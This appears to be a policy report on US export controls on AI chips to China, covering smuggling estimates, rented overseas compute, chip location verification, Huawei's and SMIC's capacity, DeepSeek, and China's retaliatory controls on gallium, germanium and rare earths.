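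Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about four times the 162,000 H100s needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's. But smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A company with 300 H100s would need about 133 years to finish a run that size. It could still use them to run experiments, distill models or serve customers.

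### What trade statistics can show

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a larger estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If servers and cooling double each chip's rated power, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s, or 540,000 B300s with the computing power of about 1.3 million H100s. Either figure is within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis probably included chips that arrived in 2026.

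Part of its public evidence is a mismatch in customs data. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The main reason is that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. If Taiwan shipped $10 million of servers directly to China and another $740 million to Malaysian companies that lawfully resold them to China, Taiwan would report $10 million and China would report $750 million, a ratio of 75 without any smuggling. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

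SemiAnalysis acknowledges both problems and relies more on prices. Chinese imports linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. The firm finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

Prices are better evidence than the mismatch, but they do not show whether a particular sale was licensed. SemiAnalysis also compares chip shipments with the data centres it can find outside China, but some of the difference could be chips in data centres it has missed. It sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check its 1.5-gigawatt estimate.

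### Megaspeed and Nvidia's change of position

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators by November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to press reporting that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 would be worth roughly $1.7 billion. Their absence from those sites does not prove that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

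The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June, at least five months after the investigation began, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Justice Department has not publicly accused Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing, but House Democrats have asked whether anyone halted the Commerce inquiry.

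In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China (*What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

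In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang still maintained that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought would pass them on to China. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. That may not settle Nvidia's legal position, because US export rules also count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. Investigators would need to find out what warnings Nvidia received and when.

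Huang gave House investigators little help with such questions in a private interview two days earlier. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to a committee summary in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The Senate committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

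### Rented computers

Renting is even harder to measure than smuggling, because cloud companies don't publish how much their customers use. ChinaTalk counted the known data centres that Chinese companies use abroad, including a large ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for sites it had not found. It asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese customers, but none would say.

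Distance is probably less of an obstacle to using this compute for large training runs than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can do so because distance slows communication, but a developer in Beijing can send its data to Johor once and start a run there. The chips that constantly exchange data during training are then in the same building. A bigger difficulty is that much of the rented compute is scattered among sites.

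The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It expected rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million, and China's total from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on the study.

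Seven percent of that total is about 620,000, slightly less than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025, so the Institute for Progress must have assumed less smuggling or expected some older chips to go out of use. Its forecast predates the November 2026 rule on rented compute, so it describes roughly what China would have had without the rule.

Some American officials may have had reasons not to restrict renting. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that it let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American cloud providers and preserved leverage for later. Washington's view depends on the providers sharing what they know, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no sign that they tell the government how much compute Chinese customers use. Renting did preserve leverage, since BIS could restrict rentals in November without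 recovering any chips.

The rule quickly affected lawful trade. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

### More inspectors and duties on sellers

BIS has had few people to check where chips go. As recently as 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. With more inspectors, BIS could quickly detect large losses by choosing chips at random from sales records and asking their owners to show them. If 37% were missing, the share in the Megaspeed figures, inspectors who checked ten chips would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.63¹⁰). If only 1% were missing, the chance would be about 10%, and inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to raise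 it to 95%.

The operator must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose or when they will come. Inspectors also need the host country's permission, as they did in Singapore. A country that earns money from data centres may not want American officials arriving without notice.

Congress or BIS could instead make sellers and cloud companies do more of the checking. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. ChinaTalk argues that the government cannot measure or enforce limits on rented compute without this information. Sellers know their direct customers better than BIS does, but they often know little about later buyers, and they lose revenue when they refuse a sale. If penalties are heavy, a company that cannot tell lawful buyers from risky ones may stop selling to a whole region.

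Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has created a committee on export controls. Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling on its own. That is probably true, but it also shifts some of the responsibility to the government.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to ensure that the location of advanced chips can be verified. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and it is one of three chip bills that Congress may add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

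The strictest option in the bill has the chip respond to signals. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from a chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so they can cause false alarms but can't hide a diverted chip.

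The method depends on keeping the key secret and having trusted servers near every lawful data centre. A chip that does not reply might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security, so someone would still have to check in person.

Companies disagree about whether the requirement is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Its "Fleet Intelligence" technology, which Huang told senators helps detect smuggling, suggests at least some monitoring is feasible.

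The bill may also be weaker than its supporters suggest. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of signals from the chip. Regular inspections would give owners time to prepare. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

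Nvidia objects that hackers could also exploit any hidden means of controlling a chip from outside. This objection is strongest against a "kill switch" that turns a chip off. A location check needs neither that power nor access to the customer's data, but its software could still contain flaws. Buyers also have privacy concerns, since a foreign bank or defence ministry might not want an American company to know where its computers are. A check that reports only the country would reveal less, but the buyer would have to trust that it did nothing more. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking, so the proposals were already making lawful sales harder.

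Location checks would also fail to detect Chinese developers renting compute abroad. A chip in Johor would correctly register as being in Malaysia even while training a model for a developer in Beijing. To detect this, BIS has to know who the customer is. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group expects Washington to settle for something between robust enforcement and bargaining with China over access.

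## Whether China can replace the chips it is denied

By July 2026 Chinese companies supplied more than half of the AI chips sold in China, though Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models there, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Market share is a poor measure of whether China can replace foreign chips, because export controls hold down the foreign share. A more useful measure is how much computing power Chinese factories can produce compared with Nvidia, and how fast that is changing. The controls also cover chipmaking machines and memory, so one weak stage can limit the whole supply chain.

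| Stage | Main Chinese suppliers | Output in 2026 | Compared with the leaders | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Huawei, Cambricon | About 1.5 million Huawei chips; Cambricon's target is 500,000 | Huawei's best has about a seventh of the B300's arithmetic speed | Too little HBM |
| Manufacturing | SMIC | About 60,000 advanced wafers a month | Half the transistor density of TSMC's 3 nm process | No EUV machines |
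| HBM | CXMT, XMC | Perhaps enough for 240,000 Huawei chips | About two generations behind | New production lines with low yields |
| Lithography machines | SMEE, Huawei's partners | No EUV machines in production use | More than a decade behind ASML | Light source and optics |
| Software | Huawei | Not applicable | Years behind Nvidia's | Fewer users to find and fix faults |

### Huawei and Cambricon

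Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does eight-bit arithmetic at half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Its memory is more competitive, at 4 terabytes per second, half the speed of Nvidia's newer B300. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can serve users, so the 950DT is a better substitute for serving models than for training them.

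Epoch AI worked out Huawei's output by adding up the memory it could get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the 950PR to work around its HBM shortage. The chip processes users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory, so Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers.

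Huawei's earlier output also relied heavily on foreign factories. According to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC and used them in its 2024 and 2025 chips. China therefore could not have made all 800,000 of Huawei's 2025 accelerators alone.

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, wants to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but it must compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. Analysts usually compare its widely used Siyuan 590 with Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020.

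### Printing fine patterns without EUV

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several steps with deep ultraviolet light. It can split a layer's pattern between several masks, for example by printing every second line with one mask and the lines between with another. It can also print a set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. The remaining film forms two narrow lines for each original one, and repeating the process gives four.

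Every extra exposure must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and every extra step can add defects. If a process had 30 extra steps and each one ruined 1% of the dies, the factory would lose 26% of them (1 − 0.99³⁰). The extra steps also occupy machines, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. According to a Taiwanese report cited by TrendForce, this probably makes it hard for chips made on SMIC's newest process to match American AI chips on cost.

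Low yields probably explain why Huawei made its dies smaller. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. If 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the same density of defects would leave 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies working, but only 18% of the larger ones. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, though each chip would contain less silicon.

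SMIC's newest process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, fewer than TSMC achieved in the iPhone 13's processor in 2021. TSMC's 3 nm process, which Nvidia's Rubin chips use, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5 nm process before 2030.

Wafer supply is less of a problem. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* projected that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

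### Memory, machines and software

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, nearly doubled its share of world DRAM revenue in a year, to 9% in the third quarter of 2026. HBM is harder to make because CXMT also has to stack the dies. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so much of the capacity added in 2026 will not yield finished accelerators until 2027.

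Even the 2026 estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Memory costs have already helped raise the prices of some Chinese AI chips by as much as 50% in two months, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026).

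China is furthest behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even after a machine prints one good chip, it may take years to reach thousands of wafers a month, as ASML's did.

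CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Immature software can waste much of a chip's speed. On one Nvidia system, switching to a different program for running models raised output nearly fivefold. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly if more Chinese developers use it, because they would find its faults and advise Huawei on the design of its next chip. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code and made its 950 chip easier to program for people used to Nvidia's chips.

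### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 B300s in a rack, while Huawei's new system links 8,192 Ascend 950s. On paper, the Huawei system can do as much arithmetic as about 1,200 B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's racks.

Any chip in the Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot provide that for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and 8 groups in the full system. Data travelling between groups passes through shared links that can become congested, so software has to assign work in a way that keeps the heaviest data exchange between nearby chips. Assigning work this way is easier for models made of many "experts", small networks only a few of which process each token. Huawei has not published enough measurements to show how well the system does it.

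It also uses a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's previous system, with 384 chips, did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip rack but drew 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much per operation.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, can supply up to 286 megawatts to its computers but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, so Horinger has about 30% of its power and less computing capacity per megawatt. This comparison may understate the efficiency of Huawei's chips if some of Horinger's power is unused or goes to ordinary servers.

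China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes its rapid expansion of electricity supply as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. China's data centres have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Those totals include data centres with no AI chips, but they suggest that China has a greater shortage of advanced chips than of data centres to put them in.

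### How long replacement might take

Huawei says it will release a new Ascend chip every year through 2029. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has moved the next one, the 960DT, forward by nine months to early 2027. Nvidia's chips are improving too, and Epoch AI expects the gap in arithmetic speed between the two companies' best chips to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

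If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supply would raise that to only 11%. By then memory would also be less of an obstacle, and the weakness of Huawei's processors would matter more.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China makes 18 times as much HBM in late 2030 as in late 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia is producing 23 million in 2026, so Huawei would still be at least four years behind in annual output. But by then it could supply enough chips for several training runs the size of today's frontier runs.

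Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of processor circuits to fit in more transistors without printing smaller ones. It already uses this method, called LogicFolding, in phone chips, but does not expect to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. As with HBM, the main difficulties are defective dies and trapped heat, and both are worse for large processor dies than for phone chips.

Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that China's industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030. If the ministry counts sixteen-bit operations, that is equivalent to about 10 million H100s, less than half of Nvidia's output this year.

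### How much compute China has

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the chips. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

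Other estimates are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15%, though the dataset covered only some of the world's large systems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one.

These figures mostly measure where chips are located, so they understate how much compute Chinese developers can use. By ChinaTalk's estimates, these developers rent more than half as much compute abroad as they have at home. If 10% of the world's compute is in China, renting at that rate would give its developers access to about 16%.

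### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones by comparing the dates on which each first reached a given level of performance. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

More recent estimates roughly agree. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, a writer on China, puts the lag at six to nine months but does not explain how he measured it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says the lag has grown to nine months, from three to six.

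These estimates share weaknesses. They compare released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones. A developer can also train a model to do well on the tests. If American models improve twice as fast as before, a steady eight-month lag covers twice as much progress.

China's lag in AI models is small given that it has perhaps a seventh to a ninth of America's compute. Chinese developers publish useful research, choose efficient designs and can distill American models. But Parrack argues that compute will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, and serving many users still takes many chips.

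Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI systems abroad because it cannot meet demand in China. Huawei's delay is better evidence of a shortage than developers' statements, because developers may exaggerate a shortage to explain poor results, but a manufacturer with chips to spare has little reason to turn away foreign customers.

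### What DeepSeek showed

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Many investors took the two models as proof that developers no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

DeepSeek reported that V3's final training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This figure covered only computing time for that run, leaving out staff and, as DeepSeek's paper said, earlier research and experiments. Journalists often compared it with what American companies spent on whole research programmes.

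DeepSeek still saved computation. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 3.3×10²⁴ operations by the usual formula (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Meta had used more than ten times as many for its largest Llama 3 model five months earlier, and V3 did better on most tests.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as the H100, so V3 did not show that a Chinese developer could manage without American chips. DeepSeek had also benefited from about 10,000 A100s that the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, bought before the export controls. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In a December 2025 paper on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge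 than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it.

Earlier in 2025, DeepSeek had tried to train another model, R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Hart reports that DeepSeek nonetheless plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia.

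DeepSeek's order would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The ordered chips would equal about 81,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months if the software worked as well as Nvidia's. But DeepSeek could use them only to serve customers, so the order would not prove that it can train a frontier model on Chinese chips.

### Separating the controls from other causes

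Export controls are only one reason Chinese developers have less compute than American ones. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably buy fewer chips even in a free market. The controls are partly responsible for this low revenue, since a company that lacks chips can serve fewer customers. Beijing also reduces supply by discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips.

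The latest delays also have more than one possible cause. Z.AI may postpone its GLM-5.5 model from November 2026 to 2027, and Moonshot AI may release major models at least twelve months apart instead of six, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*. The United States had just restricted rented compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also tightened their limits on using their models' outputs to train other models.

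No group of developers is available for a good comparison, which would require similar money, staff and access to American models' answers but different access to advanced chips. Mistral, France's leading developer, could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, yet the best open models at the end of 2026 are Chinese. Access to chips is therefore not enough to produce the best open models. But Mistral also has less money than Alibaba or ByteDance, so its results cannot show how those companies would have done without controls.

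Researchers could learn more by comparing Chinese companies with each other. If the November rule matters, developers that relied heavily on rented chips should fall behind those with their own, even though both face the same limits on using American models' outputs. The comparison would have to cover at least a year, because models released now mostly reflect compute that developers obtained earlier.

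The evidence that export controls have held China back is stronger for hardware than for models. The controls deny SMIC EUV machines and Huawei most of the HBM it wants, and Epoch AI can trace how each shortage reduces output. The controls have therefore almost certainly left China with less compute than it would otherwise have. It is unknown how many months of China's lag in models they explain.

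### Sell or deny

Jensen Huang and others who favour selling chips to China argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them and stay dependent on American technology. They say that refusing to sell gives Huawei customers and revenue it could not otherwise win. Opponents of sales reply that China will replace American chips as soon as it can, whether or not it can buy them now, so sales only give it more compute in the meantime. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, argues that the United States should sell its AI systems widely, but not to China.

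Sales figures fit the claim that denying China chips helps its chipmakers. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China, 86% more than a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, according to IDC research cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, has since said that the company's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China. Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026) reports that revenue at Biren, a smaller designer, rose almost 2,000%, from less than $10 million to $183.9 million.

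But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so more Nvidia sales would take few customers from it now. It also cannot raise output until it gets more HBM. Demand matters more over several years, because revenue pays for research and new factories. The argument about software is stronger. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after failing with Huawei's Ascend chips, so dependence on Nvidia's software was real, and every developer that has to use CANN, Huawei's own software, helps Huawei improve it.

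China's push for self-sufficiency predates the export controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China. But Chinese developers kept buying Nvidia's chips while they could, so the controls gave private companies a reason to support a policy they had mostly ignored.

China's government has since restricted purchases of foreign chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Reuters reported that November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. Selling chips to China can keep it dependent only if its government lets companies buy them, and the government has good reason to let in just enough to cover the shortage while Huawei expands.

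The strongest argument for denial is the amount of compute at stake. BIS had approved roughly 880,000 chips for China by May 2026. If all were H200s, they would provide as much compute as Huawei's entire output for the year. China would get most of that benefit at once, while any added dependence on Nvidia would last only as long as Beijing allowed it.

Much of this dispute concerns finished accelerators, but Huawei's output depends more on the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines. If the United States allowed H200 sales but kept those controls, China would gain compute quickly, but Huawei would still lack the memory, and SMIC would still lack the machines, needed to replace Nvidia's best chips.

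## What China can withhold in return

American companies lose revenue when the United States blocks chip sales to China. China can add to the harm by withholding metals that American factories need. It produces nearly all of the world's new gallium, most of its rare earths, and a large share of its germanium and antimony. If losing these metals would hurt the United States more than it is willing to accept, China can limit how far Washington goes with chip controls.

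### Why the metals come from China

Geology explains little of China's position. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). American manufacturers used about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025, which is the amount in about 380,000 tonnes of bauxite. The world mines roughly a thousand times that much bauxite every year.

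Gallium is a by-product of aluminium production, so its supply responds slowly to price. At the 2025 import price of $580 a kilogram, the gallium in a tonne of bauxite was worth $29 even if a refinery recovered all of it, so nobody opens a bauxite mine for the gallium. Aluminium producers dissolve the ore in caustic soda, and refineries can recover the gallium by passing the liquid through a resin that captures it. Most refineries outside China never installed the equipment to do this. Germanium is also a by-product, recovered mainly from zinc smelting and coal ash.

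Chinese refineries could produce 140,000 kilograms of gallium a year in 2010 and about 600,000 by 2016, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2021). A glut began in 2012, and producers in Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing gallium one after another by 2016. The United States had stopped in 1987. China now has the capacity to make 1.6 million kilograms a year and makes about 900,000, compared with 9,000 from Japan and Russia together.

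Refining is the difficult stage in producing rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025 but has only about half of the known reserves, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). The metals are so alike chemically that separating them takes hundreds of steps, and China does about 90% of that work. Its control is greatest over heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong when they get hot. At least five American companies were developing plants to refine heavy rare earths in 2025, but none had sustained commercial production.

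China has a much weaker position in antimony. It mined about 36% of the world's supply in 2025, and Russia and Tajikistan mined most of the rest (Klochko 2026, *Antimony*).

### What AI hardware needs from them

The processors and memory in an accelerator are mostly silicon. The metals matter more in the equipment around the chip and in the machines that make it.

| Material | Uses in AI hardware | Larger or more sensitive uses elsewhere |
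|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power converters, lasers for optical links | Radar, phones, LEDs |
| Germanium | Cores of optical fibres, some transistor layers | Infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites |
| Antimony | Flame retardants in plastics, backup batteries | Ammunition, car batteries |
| Rare earths | Magnets in chipmaking machines and disk drives | Cars, wind turbines, weapons |

Gallium nitride power transistors contain very little gallium. A manufacturer might make them by growing a film of gallium nitride 5 micrometres thick on a silicon wafer 200 millimetres across. The film contains about 0.8 grams of gallium, enough for around 3,000 transistors of 10 square millimetres each. Even if the process wastes nine tenths of the gallium, the manufacturer needs only 8 grams, which cost less than $5 at the 2025 import price. A data centre operator could also use ordinary silicon power transistors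 and lose somewhat more electricity.

### From licences to a ban

In July 2023, nine months after the first American controls on AI chips, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium. The requirement applied to every destination, but Chinese customs data show no exports of gallium metal to the United States after June 2023, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026).

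In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. It also tightened its checks on graphite exports. The ban changed little for gallium, because licensing had already stopped most shipments.

The rare-earth controls of April 2025 had a more visible effect. Days after President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. The US government responded by stopping sales of chip design software to China, then lifted that restriction in July after China agreed to speed up magnet licences. That month the US also decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, which Commerce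 Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the deal on magnets.

That is the best evidence that China can trade minerals for access to American technology. It is not conclusive, because Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the H20 and the Trump administration had its own reasons to want the sales.

### Borrowing the American method

On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made in other countries. Jones Day (2025), a law firm, identifies three American devices in the new rules:

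- A content threshold. Certain foreign-made products needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of their value, as explained in CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. The usual American threshold for US parts in a foreign product is 25%.
- A foreign direct product rule. China claimed authority over certain rare-earth goods made abroad with Chinese technology, even if they contained no Chinese material.
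- A 50% ownership rule, which extended restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.

Under China's rules, a Japanese company would have needed the Chinese government's permission to ship a $50 magnet made in Japan to a toolmaker in the Netherlands if the magnet contained 10 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.2% of its value. The rules also covered sputtering targets, the blocks of metal from which deposition machines knock atoms onto a wafer.

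China aimed part of its rare-earth controls at AI. Its commerce ministry planned to individually review applications for rare earths used in logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory with at least 256 layers, or the equipment to make and test them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements No. 61*. The individual review also covered AI with potential military uses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An official could therefore have delayed parts for TSMC's leading-edge factories while approving magnets for washing machines.

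Beijing could have enforced the rules by cutting a magnet maker off from future rare earths, much as BIS can cut a foundry off from American spare parts. But rare earths from several mines can end up in one alloy, so companies would have had to trace tiny amounts through many suppliers' paperwork.

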